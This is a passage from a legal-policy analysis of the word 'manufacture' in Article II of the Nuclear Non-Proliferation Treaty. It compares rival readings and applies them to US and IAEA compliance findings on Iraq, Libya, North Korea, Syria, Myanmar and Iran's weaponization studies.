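American diplomats came close to this position in April 2004, when they told other NPT parties that Iran's goal was to develop a nuclear weapon "in violation of its Article II commitments" (Ford 2012, *Iran, Nonproliferation, and the IAEA*). The lawyer Eldon Greenberg, quoted in *What's Intent Got to Do With It?*, would presume a weapons purpose, and therefore a breach, when an activity carries a great risk of proliferation, it has no reasonable civil justification, and safeguards are not certain to control it.

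Joyner disputes the claim about the treaty's purpose. According to the Arms Control Association's critical review of his book, he argues that the NPT has three equal purposes, so preventing proliferation has no priority over peaceful nuclear energy or disarmament. If he is right, an interpreter could not broaden the ban at the expense of civil energy. This would matter a great deal for enrichment but hardly at all for warhead design, which contributes nothing to civil energy or disarmament. Someone who reads "manufacture" broadly could therefore accept his argument and still hold that Article II covers weapons research.

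A narrow reader would also deny that a ban that applies only late in weapons development defeats the treaty, because the treaty also relies on inspections under Article III. According to Spies, the prevailing view is that a state could not breach Article II without also breaking the safeguards rules. At the 2005 review conference, the United States delegate offered a counterexample: in an extreme case, a party might make a full mock-up of the non-nuclear shell of a bomb while obeying the safeguards rules on all its nuclear material. The example shows that safeguards cannot replace Article II. But it refutes only the view that manufacture means final assembly, because the narrow reading already covers the making of parts, including those in the mock-up.

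The claim that a programme is a single undertaking is the most doubtful of the three. A "programme" has no clearer beginning than "manufacture" does. It could begin with a cabinet decision, a line in a budget or a physicist's first notes, all steps that Alva Myrdal had thought too early to ban. A defender of the broad reading could answer that only organized work counts, with staff, money and orders. That rule would be sensible, and many countries similarly punish conspiracy before anyone commits the planned crime. But they make conspiracy a separate offence rather than stretching the definition of "murder" or "theft" to cover it. An interpreter can use the treaty's purpose to choose between possible meanings of "manufacture", but not to add a separate ban on planning.

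### The middle reading: special parts and purpose

The middle reading follows the American guidance of 1968:

1. Manufacture includes making prototypes and single-use components.
2. Whether any other work counts depends on its purpose.
3. Outsiders can infer that purpose from facts.

In 2005 the State Department published a list of "warning signs" to explain how it makes such inferences. Ford, who reprints the passage, knew of no other government that had ever published its standard. The signs are:

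- undeclared nuclear facilities
- purchases that do not fit a civil programme, for example through front companies or with false papers
- more security than a civil plant needs
- safeguards violations that look deliberate, not careless
- a nuclear programme that makes little sense for civil purposes but a lot for weapons, such as making heavy water in a country whose civil plants do not use it

A narrow reader can accept the point about prototypes and single-use components, since both are physical objects. But it is hard to keep the category small enough that outsiders can judge a part by looking at it. The 2005 report cites William Foster's Senate testimony for a wider category, "activities related to the acquisition or testing of the non-nuclear components", which could include buying ordinary detonators. However, the report calls these activities a more direct indicator of a weapons programme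 and does not say that they are manufacture in themselves. Judging them still requires evidence of purpose.

Spies objects that a state might show several of the warning signs without wanting a bomb. It might want its own fuel production for prestige or naval propulsion, and governments often spend money on things that make no strict economic sense. Ford (2010), in *Dumbing-Down Iranian Compliance Analysis*, accepts that assessing intent is "a judgment call" but argues that some judgments are clearly better than others. He adds that if purpose were ignored, every dual-use activity would be lawful as long as the IAEA inspected it. Spies's explanations are more plausible for an uneconomic enrichment plant than for forged customs papers, although a state under an embargo might forge papers to buy equipment for a power station.

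James Acton is more pessimistic about inferring intent. In *The Problem with Nuclear Mind Reading*, Acton (2009) argues that emphasizing intent leads to "irresolvable arguments about ambiguous activities" and makes decisive action less likely. He is criticizing the IAEA, which in his view treats a state's intentions as important although its inspectors cannot assess them. Ford is defending inferences by governments, which have intelligence services and can take political responsibility for a judgment, so the two men could both be right. But Acton's worry applies to governments too, because one that wants to avoid a confrontation can always find the evidence of purpose too weak.

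The readings agree more often than their supporters might suggest, as a few cases show.

| Activity | Narrow | Middle | Broad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making a full set of bomb parts without assembling them | Breach | Breach | Breach |
| Making dual-use switches for a planned warhead | Doubtful | Breach if the purpose is proved | Breach |
| Enriching uranium under inspection for a planned bomb | No breach yet | Evidence of purpose tends to show a breach | Breach |
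| Calculating a warhead's performance for a national bomb programme | No breach | Unclear | Breach |
| Making the same calculation to understand an enemy's bomb | No breach | Probably no breach | No breach |

The middle reading seems the best of the three for physical work. It fits the ordinary meaning of "manufacture" reasonably well, and a state cannot escape it by choosing parts that also have a civil use. For calculation alone, the narrow reading is stronger. It fits the word's ordinary meaning, the treaty has no wording about preparation, and the United States said that the treaty does not ban all contributing research. The only argument for the broad reading is the treaty's purpose.

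### Treaties with wider verbs

Four other treaties use verbs that cover earlier work than "manufacture" does.

| Treaty | Verbs | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | "develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire or retain" | Germs and toxins in types and amounts justified for protective or other peaceful purposes |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | "develop, produce, otherwise acquire, stockpile or retain" | Toxic chemicals meant for permitted purposes, in suitable types and amounts |
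| Treaty of Pelindaba (Africa), 1996 | "conduct research on, develop, manufacture, stockpile or otherwise acquire" | Peaceful uses of nuclear science |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW), 2017 | "develop, test, produce, manufacture, otherwise acquire" | Nuclear energy for peaceful purposes |

The lists support the narrow reader's point that states know how to ban development when they want to. But they don't prove that each verb covers something different, because the TPNW lists both "produce" and "manufacture", which overlap almost completely. Treaty drafters often add near-synonyms to be safe.

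In all four treaties, the purpose of the work matters. The biological convention lets a laboratory grow a dangerous germ to test a vaccine, so an inspector who finds the germ must judge whether the amount fits the stated purpose. The word "develop" raises the same problem for nuclear weapons. According to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The prohibition on developing, producing, manufacturing, or otherwise acquiring nuclear weapons*, making fissile material is forbidden development under the TPNW when a state intends to use it to produce nuclear explosives. Dual-use components such as guidance systems are forbidden only when the state intends to put them in nuclear weapons.

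The Treaty of Pelindaba goes furthest because it bans research on nuclear explosive devices, which includes calculating how a warhead would perform, even if nobody builds anything. But many studies of neutrons or high explosives could help someone build a bomb without being about bombs, so the parties could still disagree about what counts as research "on" a device.

Using a wider verb therefore moves the boundary to an earlier stage, where innocent and forbidden work are harder to tell apart. But it also removes a defence available under the NPT, where a government that admits to designing a warhead can still argue that design is not manufacture. That argument fails under the Treaty of Pelindaba, so the government has to dispute the facts, for example by denying that the work was on a nuclear explosive.

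### Who decides

The NPT has no standing body that assesses whether parties comply with it, and the IAEA does not do so either. In late 2012 the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists published a debate on the agency's role in Iran between Ford, Joyner and Andreas Persbo, who had written on nuclear safeguards for a European research consortium. *IAEA Legal Standards* (Ford 2012) reprints the opening essays. The three argue about what the agency may investigate, not about what "manufacture" means.

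Joyner argued that the IAEA could check only that Iran had not diverted its declared nuclear material, and that the agency had no authority to investigate weaponization or publish assessments of it. Ford replied that Iran's safeguards agreement covers "all" nuclear material, and that on Joyner's interpretation a state could escape inspection by leaving something out of its declaration. Persbo borrowed a comparison from Hans Blix, a former head of the agency, to a tax inspector, who checks that the income on a return is correct but may also check that the return is complete. Persbo thought the agency could follow up signs of weaponization because they are indicators that a state is misusing nuclear material.

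Ford and Persbo have the better argument on undeclared material. Joyner argued in his last essay that the agency may use only the procedures the agreement sets out. But the agreement also allows special inspections, and Persbo points out that the agency would hardly need them if its job were only to check what a state declares.

Ford and Joyner disagree less than their tone suggests about weapons work that involves no nuclear material. Ford wrote the same month that such work would not ordinarily fall within the agency's jurisdiction under Iran's safeguards agreement. He thought the agency could ask about it because Iran had promised extra cooperation and the Security Council had later ordered Iran to answer. Joyner denied that the Council could expand the powers of another international organization.

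All three accepted that a finding about safeguards does not settle whether a state has complied with the treaty. Joyner wrote that breaking a safeguards agreement is not in itself a breach of the treaty. Persbo called the agreement a separate contract and said that Iran's compliance with the NPT "has not been established". Ford held that the agency's job is not to assess or enforce compliance with the NPT. On the blog Arms Control Law, Joyner went further and called the weaponization allegations "irrelevant to Iran's international legal obligations". The allegations would be irrelevant to Article II only if the article did not cover the alleged work, and Joyner did not argue for that reading in the exchange with Ford and Persbo.

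The separation affects when a state can be penalized. Spies finds only one possible penalty in the NPT, the loss of the Article IV right to nuclear energy, and it depends on a breach of Article I or II. A state can therefore break the safeguards rules without any penalty under the treaty itself, unless somebody shows that it was also trying to get a bomb, and the treaty gives nobody the job of deciding whether it was.

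Individual governments can reach their own conclusions, but a new administration may reach different ones. By Ford's account, the State Department's 2005 report found Iran in breach of both the ban on manufacture and the ban on assistance. The 2010 report, under a new administration, found no current breach of Article II, cut the discussion of the article from 639 words to 162, and dropped the warning signs. Ford, who had represented the earlier administration at the 2005 review conference, accused its successor of deleting the standard to avoid an awkward verdict. American intelligence agencies had also revised their view of Iran's programme between the two reports, which may explain part of the change. Ford says other governments mostly avoided the question and spoke only of Iran's "nonproliferation obligations".

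Review conferences are unlikely to do better, because they work by consensus and the accused state takes part. The Security Council can act, but it doesn't need to interpret Article II to do so. The IAEA's Board of Governors may report a state to the Council if the agency cannot verify that no material has gone to weapons. Persbo notes that the Board must first give the state "every reasonable opportunity" to reassure it. The Council can then impose new duties to maintain international peace and security. In December 2006, Resolution 1737 ordered Iran to suspend enrichment and reprocessing, including research and development, and to give inspectors access to people, purchasing records and certain military workshops. The Council thus banned Iran from doing research that Article II does not mention, without finding that Iran had manufactured anything.

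The Security Council's five permanent members, each with a veto, are the five states that Article II does not bind. The Council or the General Assembly could ask the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion on "manufacture", but neither has.

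## Weapons research by other members of the treaty

No court interprets Article II, so the closest thing to a body of decided cases is a series of compliance reports that the US State Department sends to Congress. In the August 2005 report, the department found that Iraq, Libya, North Korea and Iran had breached Article II. In the April 2025 report, which covers conduct in 2024, it repeated the finding only for North Korea. No 2026 report seems to be public yet. These are one government's judgments, and they rest partly on classified evidence, so the published reasons may be incomplete.

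The U.S. State Department presented its 2005 findings as the first to specify violations of the NPT article by article, although by its own account it had found as early as January 1993 that Iraq had violated Article II. It separated the articles because a country can break its safeguards agreement under Article III by simple error, whereas in the department's view a breach of Article II is always "a willful subversion" of the treaty's central promise. An Article II finding is therefore always an accusation about purpose, while a safeguards finding need not be, because the department holds that neither a lack of intent nor later cooperation with inspectors excuses a safeguards violation.

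Breaches of Article III range from late paperwork to hidden enrichment plants. In 2005 the U.S. State Department counted about 47 parties that had failed to bring a safeguards agreement into force on time. By 2024, according to the department, only Equatorial Guinea, Guinea and Somalia still had none in force, and it did not assess any of the three for a weapons programme.

### Iraq before and after 1991

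Iraq ratified the NPT in October 1969, so Article II bound it from the day the treaty came into force. Its safeguards agreement followed in 1972. The U.S. State Department describes a large secret programme before the 1991 Gulf War. At the Tuwaitha research centre, Iraqi scientists secretly irradiated material in a safeguarded reactor, then used it in an undeclared reprocessing experiment. They also tried nearly every known method of enriching uranium. They got furthest with electromagnetic separation, which uses magnets to sort heavier uranium atoms from lighter ones, and were still developing two production-scale plants for it in 1991. Iraq had also built a facility for developing and assembling nuclear weapons.

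The department called this programme "a clear violation" of Article II and cited the secret facilities, including the one for weapons assembly, among its main evidence. Yet its public account does not describe any finished bomb parts. If "manufacture" is read narrowly, to cover only making a device or its components, it is doubtful that Iraq had manufactured anything. It had been trying to produce the material for a bomb and had constructed a building for assembling one. Someone who accepts the narrow reading could still find a breach of the separate ban on foreign assistance, since inspectors later complained that Iraq was withholding details of the help it had received. But the department did not base its finding on assistance. If it is hard to find a programme as large as Iraq's in violation under the narrow reading, that is a strong argument against that reading.

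Iraq disputed the facts and does not seem to have defended itself with the narrow reading. After the war it hid equipment and documents, secretly destroyed other equipment and denied what its key facilities had been for.

Iraq's conduct after 1991 raises the separate question of whether a state breaches Article II by preserving the ability to build a bomb later. In 2004 Charles Duelfer, who led the American search for Iraq's weapons, reported that Saddam Hussein had ended the nuclear programme in 1991 but wanted to be able to revive it. Iraq had kept blueprints and components hidden, and its government had ordered key technical teams to stay together. Its research on an electromagnetic gun and a copper vapour laser could have helped a revived weapons programme, though the investigators found no sign that this was the purpose.

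The U.S. State Department summarized all this but confined its formal Article II finding to the years before 1991. (An earlier summary in the same chapter lists Iraq among the countries in breach "during the reporting period", mainly 2002 to the start of 2004, but this looks like loose drafting.) The finding agrees with a literal reading of the 1968 test, under which Australia's wish for an option would not have been a breach either. But it is weak support for that reading, because the department had less need of Article II for the years after 1991. The UN Security Council had ordered Iraq after the war to declare and destroy its prohibited weapons programmes, so hidden blueprints were a problem whatever "manufacture" meant. In November 2002 the Council stated that Iraq was in "material breach" of its obligations.

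### Libya's purchases

Libya ratified the treaty in May 1975 and bought much of what it needed for a bomb. It had a secret gas centrifuge programme, a supply of uranium hexafluoride to feed the centrifuges and an undeclared plant for converting uranium. It had also experimented with separating plutonium. The network of A.Q. Khan, a Pakistani engineer who sold nuclear technology abroad, supplied it with documents on how to design a nuclear weapon. In December 2003, after nine months of secret talks with the United States and the United Kingdom, Libya renounced the programme and agreed to let the two countries help dismantle it.

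The U.S. State Department relied on the ban on assistance. It concluded that Libya had "sought and received assistance for the expressed purpose of manufacturing nuclear weapons", so it did not have to decide whether Libya had begun to manufacture anything, which would have been hard to show. In 1995 the department had judged that the Libyan programme was still in its early stages.

Article II forbids states even to seek assistance "in the manufacture" of a weapon, and people commonly look for help before they start. It is therefore a weak objection that nobody can assist manufacture that has not begun. It is harder to decide how early help can count as assistance in manufacture, since centrifuges also have civil uses. Libya could not rely on the 1968 guidance on safeguarded enrichment, because its centrifuge programme was secret and the country's leader, Muammar Qadhafi, had admitted the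 purpose. He said publicly in March 2004 that Libya had sought nuclear weapons during the Cold War but that a bomb now endangered the country that owned it.

The design documents make Libya the closest of these cases to weapons research alone. But the department considered them together with Libya's long interest in nuclear weapons and its purchases, and did not decide whether the documents alone would have been enough. The finding also concerns a design that came from abroad, so it does not show how the department would judge a state whose own physicists produced one.

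The United States changed its verdict on Libya after new evidence emerged. In June 2003, the department reported only that Libya showed "a continuing interest in the acquisition of nuclear weapons". Two years later, it found that the same programme had breached both Article II and Article III. In between, Libya had opened its facilities and explained what they were for, but nobody had adopted a new definition.

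In March 2004 the IAEA's Board of Governors asked for a report to the Security Council on Libya's safeguards failures, "for information purposes only", and in April the Council welcomed Libya's decision to give up its weapons programmes. The American finding under Article II appeared more than a year later, when the international response was already complete, and had no effect on how other countries treated Libya.

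### North Korea and the date of its withdrawal

North Korea joined the NPT in December 1985 but did not bring its safeguards agreement into force until April 1992. The United States estimated that North Korea had enough plutonium for one or possibly two weapons by the early 1990s. In 1993 the IAEA's board found North Korea in noncompliance with the safeguards agreement. That same year, North Korea gave notice that it would leave the treaty, then suspended the notice one day before the required three months were up. Under a 1994 agreement with the United States, it froze its plutonium reactors and related plants.

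In October 2002 American diplomats confronted North Korea with evidence that it was secretly working on uranium enrichment. According to the U.S. State Department, a senior official acknowledged the programme, though North Korea later denied it. In December North Korea removed the IAEA's seals and cameras and expelled the inspectors. On 10 January 2003 it announced that its withdrawal would take effect the next day, because it counted its earlier notice of withdrawal as having one day left. The United States regarded the announcement as a new notice, under which the treaty bound North Korea for another three months.

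The earlier American reports were cautious. In 1993 the department wrote only that North Korea was trying to hide facilities that might contain evidence of a breach of Article II, Article III or both. For several years afterwards it spoke of "serious questions" about Article II, and in its June 2003 report it found a violation of the treaty without specifying the article. In 2005 it found that North Korea had manufactured and possessed nuclear weapons, and had sought and received help in manufacturing them.

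It also argued more broadly that the enrichment programme violated Article II because of its purpose alone, which was "obvious and admitted". The department said the same of North Korea's work to produce plutonium for weapons. On this reasoning, a state can breach the article by producing fissile material for a bomb, before it makes any of the bomb's other parts.

The choice between readings could have mattered here because North Korea left the treaty. It might have separated plutonium while it was a member but made its first bomb components only after its withdrawal took effect. On the narrow reading, it would then never have manufactured a weapon in breach of Article II, but on the department's reading it would have been in breach for years. The dispute over the notice would matter too, since a state could shape a metal core in three more months of membership. Outsiders could not easily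 check the dates because North Korea had expelled the inspectors and kept changing what it said about its weapons.

North Korea did not make this argument, as far as the American account shows. It said in December 2002 that it was restarting its nuclear plants to generate electricity, and it claimed a special status under the NPT, which the head of the IAEA called "legally untenable". North Korea plainly broke its safeguards agreement by removing seals and expelling inspectors, so the IAEA did not need to know when the first bomb part was made. In February 2003 the IAEA's board declared further noncompliance and sent the matter to the Security Council.

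In 2025 the U.S. State Department still judged that North Korea was violating Articles II and III when it announced its withdrawal. The department had earlier taken the view that leaving the treaty does not free a state from responsibility for its past violations. North Korea has carried out six nuclear tests since announcing its withdrawal, but under the treaty's 1967 cut-off it remains a non-nuclear-weapon state, so Article I still forbids Russia to help it manufacture nuclear weapons. In June 2024 the two countries signed a partnership treaty in which they promised to cooperate in fields including peaceful nuclear energy. The State Department warned that such cooperation could raise questions about Russia's own obligations, depending on what it involved.

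### Syria and Myanmar

Syria secretly built a facility at al-Kibar that the IAEA judged was very likely a nuclear reactor. Syria should have declared the facility and given inspectors the design. The project ended when the building was destroyed in September 2007, and inspectors later detected particles of chemically processed uranium at the site. In its 2025 report, after Bashar al-Assad had lost power in December 2024, the U.S. State Department still found Syria in violation of Article III but made no finding under Article II.

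The department does not explain the omission, even though an undeclared nuclear facility comes first on its own list of "warning signs". It may have lacked enough evidence of purpose, since Syria never made an admission like Qadhafi's. Or it may have thought an unfinished reactor was too far from a bomb to count. The first explanation would fit the middle reading of "manufacture", which depends on purpose, and the second would fit the narrow one. Because both explanations lead to the same verdict, the Syrian case does not show which reading American officials were using.

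Myanmar is a weaker case still. The U.S. State Department, which calls the country Burma, found that the available evidence did not support a conclusion that Myanmar had violated the NPT in 2024, but remained concerned about its lack of openness over past nuclear work. The department uses "violation" only when it has reached a determination, and "compliance concern" when "factual or legal uncertainty remains". In principle, a state that was known to be calculating a warhead's performance and nothing more could be a compliance concern, because the only uncertainty would be legal. Myanmar's case does not show whether the department would treat such a state that way, because the doubt is about what Myanmar did.

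The 2025 report also excludes findings that concern only possible future violations. A country that builds up its ability to make a bomb can therefore appear in the report, as Iran does, without being found in breach of Article II.

### How often "manufacture" has decided the outcome

The two reports give verdicts on six non-nuclear-weapon states.

| State | Conduct described | American finding on Article II | American finding on Article III |
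|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, before 1991 | Enrichment, reprocessing experiment, weapons assembly site | Breach | Breach |
| Libya, to 2003 | Centrifuge programme, foreign weapon designs | Breach | Breach |
| North Korea, to 2003 | Plutonium, enrichment and, by the American account, finished weapons | Breach | Breach |
| Iran | Undeclared enrichment and plutonium experiments | Breach in the 2005 report, none in the 2025 report | Breach in both |
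| Syria | Undeclared reactor | No finding | Breach |
| Myanmar | Past nuclear work it has not fully explained | No breach found | No breach found |

The United States made all four findings of an Article II breach. The IAEA board's resolutions on North Korea, Libya and Iran dealt with safeguards. After its 2005 finding on Iran, the board reported the matter to the Security Council in February 2006, according to the Congressional Research Service.

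The meaning of "manufacture" did not decide what happened to the state in any of the six cases. Iraq's programme ended with a war and forced inspections, Libya gave up its programme in a negotiated deal, and North Korea left the treaty. The word had somewhat more influence on the American verdicts. Someone who read "manufacture" narrowly might have rejected part of the reasoning on Iraq and North Korea, but would probably still have found that both breached Article II, at least through foreign assistance.

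The cases relied mainly on Article III because every state that the United States accused under Article II had also hidden nuclear material or activities from inspectors. Concealment is easier to prove than purpose, and once the board finds noncompliance, it must report the state to the Security Council. A link to weapons can still influence the judgment. The U.S. State Department argued that failing to declare even a very small amount of material could count as noncompliance if it happened during work closely related to nuclear weapons. Officials could therefore treat a laboratory experiment as serious without arguing that it was manufacture.

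The American findings are also poor precedents for a future dispute about research. For Iraq and Libya, the department concluded that "various aspects" of each programme violated Articles II and III, without matching each activity to an article. It says it looks at "the totality of the facts". That is sensible for judging a whole programme, but it leaves open whether any one activity would have been a breach on its own. All four countries the department accused had also done much more than perform calculations.

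Sweden's research on protection against nuclear weapons is the closest example of work that a government described as defensive. But according to Bergenäs, Sweden had stopped the weapons work before it signed the treaty, so Article II never applied to it.

The count of zero may also partly reflect which programmes are discovered. Enrichment plants and reactors are large, need foreign equipment and leave traces of uranium that inspectors can find years later. A few physicists running calculations leave very little evidence. If a member of the treaty had done only such calculations, its case would depend on the meaning of "manufacture" more than any of these six, but other governments would be much less likely to learn of it.

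## Iran's weaponization studies and Article II

Iran is the closest example among the NPT's members of a country that did nuclear weapons research without building a weapon. For more than a decade, the IAEA investigated whether Iranian scientists had worked on a nuclear warhead. It concluded that Iran had modelled a nuclear explosive on computers and developed some of the technology for setting one off, but it never reported that Iran had built a bomb. Iran ratified the NPT in February 1970, so Article II applied to all of this work.

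### What the IAEA concluded

Mohamed ElBaradei, then the agency's head, said in 2005 that it lacked "an all-encompassing mandate to look for every computer study on weaponization", according to the Congressional Research Service. Its position strengthened when the UN Security Council ordered Iran to cooperate with the investigation.

In November 2011 the IAEA (2011) set out its concerns about "possible military dimensions" in an annex to a report to its board. The annex covered twelve areas, from management and purchasing to preparations for a nuclear test. The information came from several member states, from Iran and from the agency's own work. The agency judged it credible overall because the technical details, the people named and the dates were consistent. Much of the material on missile warheads came from a set of papers that the agency called the "alleged studies documentation" and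 that Iran calls forgeries.

The IAEA's *Final Assessment on Past and Present Outstanding Issues regarding Iran's Nuclear Programme* (2015) reassessed the same twelve areas that December, after Iran had answered written questions and let inspectors visit some of the sites. According to the agency's information, the work began in the late 1980s at a Physics Research Centre and moved in the early 2000s into a project called the AMAD Plan, under Mohsen Fakhrizadeh. The project stopped in late 2003. Its staff recorded what they had done, then cleaned or got rid of equipment to leave little evidence of the nature of the work. Iran denied that the AMAD Plan existed but confirmed much of what the agency had learned about the organizations involved.

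The agency concluded that before the end of 2003 Iran had an organization "suitable" for coordinating work relevant to a nuclear explosive device. That finding alone leaves open whether the organization served some other purpose, but the agency's overall assessment states that Iran did such work "as a coordinated effort" until the end of 2003.

The agency was more certain about some kinds of work than others.

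| Work | The IAEA's view in 2015 | Iran's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Fast detonators | Iran developed them, and they suit a nuclear explosive but also have growing civil and conventional military uses | They made conventional explosives safer, and the oil and gas industry later needed them |
| Firing explosives at many points at once | Iran developed the technique, which has few other uses | It was for conventional munitions |
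| Explosive tests on a dummy core | The evidence contradicts Iran's account of the building, but does not prove that tests took place | The building stored chemicals |
| Computer modelling | Iran modelled a nuclear explosive device before 2004 and between 2005 and 2009 | It never modelled one |
| Neutron source to start the chain reaction | No firm conclusion | It did no such work |
| Fitting a warhead to a missile | Workshops named in the papers exist, but nothing else is confirmed | The papers are forgeries |

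Iran admits it made the detonators. Several of them can fire within a millionth of a second of one another, a precision that an implosion bomb needs because the charges around its core must go off together. Iran said its defence ministry had wanted safer detonators to prevent accidents, and it gave the agency a list of five accidents. The agency found that these did not fit the dates of the detonator programme and were unrelated to it. A second list, of six accidents, did fit the dates, though at least one did not seem to involve a detonator. The agency accepted that the oil and gas industry can use such detonators, but by Iran's own account the industry identified its need around 2007, several years after Iran had developed them.

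The work on firing explosives at many points is more suggestive. Member states reported that Iran had built a hemispherical system, the shape an implosion bomb needs, and tried it in a large experiment in 2003. Iran admitted working on flat and cylindrical systems but denied working on a hemispherical one. It also confirmed that a foreign expert had been in the country between 1996 and 2001. He had spent much of his career in his own country's nuclear weapons programme, but Iran said he had come to work on nanodiamonds.

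Satellite images supported reports that Iran had installed a large cylinder at the Parchin military complex in 2000, but could not establish its use. According to other information, it was a chamber that could contain the blast from up to 70 kilograms of high explosive, enough to test how a dummy core behaves under compression. The IAEA first asked for access in February 2012. Before Iran agreed in 2015, satellite images showed workers altering the building's walls and roof, demolishing five other structures and scraping the ground. Inspectors found neither the cylinder nor the chemical traces they would have expected if the building had long been used to store chemicals for explosives, as Iran claimed. Iran's account therefore looks false, but this does not prove what happened in the building.

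The agency's firmest finding about work with no innocent explanation concerns computer modelling. Member states described some modelling that had no use except for a nuclear explosive. Iran said it had never done such modelling, and attributed some published Iranian papers on neutron calculations to a doctoral student's research. The agency noticed that the papers' wording and figures resembled those in the studies member states had described. A forger could have copied from the papers, but the agency evidently did not think so. It did, however, call the calculations incomplete and fragmented.

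The evidence on the remaining areas was thinner. Before the final talks with Iran, the agency had already decided that one sign of work on a neutron source was weaker than it had thought. The papers on missiles described engineering studies from 2002 and 2003 on fitting a spherical payload into the Shahab 3, an Iranian missile. According to the papers, three named workshops had made parts for mock-ups. Inspectors visited two of the workshops, which matched the descriptions. This makes it less likely that the papers were entirely fabricated, but it does not show what the workshops made. The agency had received nothing new since 2011 on the warhead's fuse or on preparations for firing a test device down a deep shaft.

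The agency judged that the work had not gone beyond "feasibility and scientific studies" and acquiring some relevant skills and capabilities. It had no credible signs of such work after 2009, or that Iran had diverted nuclear material to it. The board closed its consideration of the matter on 15 December 2015. The IAEA (2018) restated the assessment in May 2018.

### Iran's defence

Iran sent a formal reply in January 2016, which the IAEA published as *Communication du 7 janvier 2016 reçue de la mission permanente* (2016). Iran denied that it had ever had an organization or a coordinated effort of the kind described, and said everything indicated that the "alleged studies" documents were fake. It accused foreign organizations of forging documents against it and named one such scheme, "Operation Merlin". Iran added that if the IAEA was referring to research on dual-use technology, that research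 had always served civil or conventional military purposes and the NPT had never prohibited it.

According to The Jordan Times' *Iran says IAEA nuclear bomb probe now 'closed'*, Abbas Araghchi, now Iran's foreign minister, had already said that the IAEA had claimed at most that some studies had taken place and then stopped. He said even this was incorrect.

Outsiders cannot fully assess the forgery claim without seeing the papers. The claim has some support, because the agency found the papers' process for making uranium salts technically flawed and much worse than the one Iran already had in its civil programme. Iran cited this as a sign of forgery, though a secret team cut off from the civil experts might also have produced a poor design. Iran also claimed vindication when the agency corrected the site of the 2003 explosive experiment from "the region of" Marivan to a location called "Marivan",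 but the agency still believed that the experiment had happened. The workshops, the detonators and Iran's partial confirmation of the organizations are all evidence that the case was not entirely invented.

Iran is right that research on dual-use technology for a conventional weapon does not breach Article II on any serious reading of "manufacture". But that argument does not cover a computer model of a nuclear explosive, which is not dual-use. Iran's only answer on that point was that the modelling never happened. In its 2016 reply it did not argue that designing a warhead would be lawful as long as nobody built one, which would have been awkward for a government that says nuclear weapons have no place in its defence policy.

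### The studies under the competing readings

The verdicts in the next table assume that the work took place and was meant to give Iran a bomb. Iran disputes both assumptions for most of these items. The second column shows how far the facts are settled.

| Work | Facts | 1968 test | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinating organization | Iran confirmed much of the structure but denies the purpose | Evidence of purpose, not manufacture in itself | No breach | Breach |
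| Fast detonators | Iran admits making them but denies the purpose | Breach | Doubtful | Breach |
| Hemispherical explosive system | Disputed | Breach | Doubtful | Breach |
| Dummy core for explosive tests | Disputed | Breach, as a single-use component | Doubtful | Breach |
| Computer model of a nuclear explosive | The IAEA found that Iran made one, and Iran denies it | Unclear | No breach | Breach |
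| Neutron source with no other use | Disputed, on weaker evidence | Breach if Iran made one | Breach if Iran made one | Breach |
| Studies of a missile warhead | Disputed | Evidence of purpose, and unclear beyond that | No breach for studies alone | Breach |

The agency was surest about the computer models, which are among the hardest items to call manufacture. The evidence is weaker for a neutron source or a dummy core, though either would be much easier to call manufacture. The detonators are the strongest candidate because they are physical objects that Iran admits making, but whether they count as manufacture still depends on their purpose. Iran's unconvincing explanations are some evidence of a weapons purpose, though a defence ministry might also hide the real reason for a conventional project.

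It is doubtful that making the dummy core counts as "manufacture" on the narrow reading, because the core would never be part of a working bomb. It fits more easily under the 1968 test, which covers objects that could have relevance only to a nuclear explosive device. However, the IAEA reported only that its information indicated simulated components had been manufactured, and did not adopt this as a conclusion.

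The broad reading treats the steps of a weapons programme as one undertaking. This fits the coordinated effort before the end of 2003 better than the later modelling, because the agency said that the activities after 2003 were not part of a coordinated effort. A few scientists might have continued old calculations without any government decision to build a bomb, so even someone who reads "manufacture" broadly could hesitate to count the work from 2005 to 2009.

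The agency's phrase about feasibility and scientific studies described how far Iran's work had advanced technically. The agency was not applying Article II, though a lawyer defending Iran could quote the phrase as proof that Iran manufactured nothing. The agency's sentence also mentions capabilities that Iran had acquired, and the detonators were more than a study.

Article II's separate ban on assistance may be easier to apply. During discussions in 2005, the agency identified a 15-page document on converting uranium compounds into metal and producing hemispheres of enriched uranium. It also had information that a secret supply network might have given Iran a weapon design in the early 1990s. The agency found no activities that it could trace directly to either. But Article II forbids a state to receive assistance in manufacture, and does not require that the state use it. Iran could answer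 that a document nobody used did not assist manufacture. If the foreign expert taught Iranians how to fire a hemisphere of explosives for a bomb, Iran received forbidden help even on the narrow reading, but if he really worked on nanodiamonds, it did not.

### The American findings from 2005 to 2022

American officials had suspected Iran since at least 1993, when they judged that it was in the early stages of a weapons programme. In June 2003 they reported that "aspects" of Iran's activity violated its NPT commitments, but they did not name an article. In its August 2005 report, the U.S. State Department found that Iran had breached Article II. It concluded from "the totality of the facts" that Iran was pursuing an effort to manufacture nuclear weapons and had sought and received help with it.

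The published reasoning is almost entirely about the production of fissile material. Iran had concealed its enrichment work for nearly twenty years and repeatedly changed its story. It described one site as a watch factory before admitting that it had tested centrifuges there. The department also argued that the programme made no economic sense. Russia had offered to supply fuel for the lifetime of Iran's power reactor at Bushehr, and Iran's own uranium deposits could not fuel even one reactor for its lifetime, though they were large enough for a weapons programme. Iran was also burning off waste natural gas that contained more energy than its planned nuclear plants would produce.

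Two of the facts were closer to weapon design. Iran had produced polonium-210, which many nuclear weapons use in their triggers, and had experimented with uranium metal. But the published section on Iran does not mention detonators, explosive tests or computer models. The main official finding that Iran breached Article II is therefore a poor guide to whether weaponization studies alone would be a breach. It shows only that the department was willing to infer a forbidden purpose from Iran's concealment and the program's poor economics.

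According to the Congressional Research Service, American intelligence agencies judged in November 2007 that Iranian military bodies had been working "under government direction to develop nuclear weapons" until autumn 2003, when the programme stopped. The State Department's 2010 report, which mainly covered 2004 to 2008, described the issues behind the 2005 finding as "unresolved". Later editions repeated this until 2016, when the department said the issues behind its earlier noncompliance findings "had been resolved".

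In April 2022 the U.S. State Department wrote that Iran would violate Article II if it were to manufacture or otherwise acquire a nuclear weapon. It also judged that Iran was not at the time carrying out the key work needed to design and develop one.

### Whether the facts, the law or the politics changed

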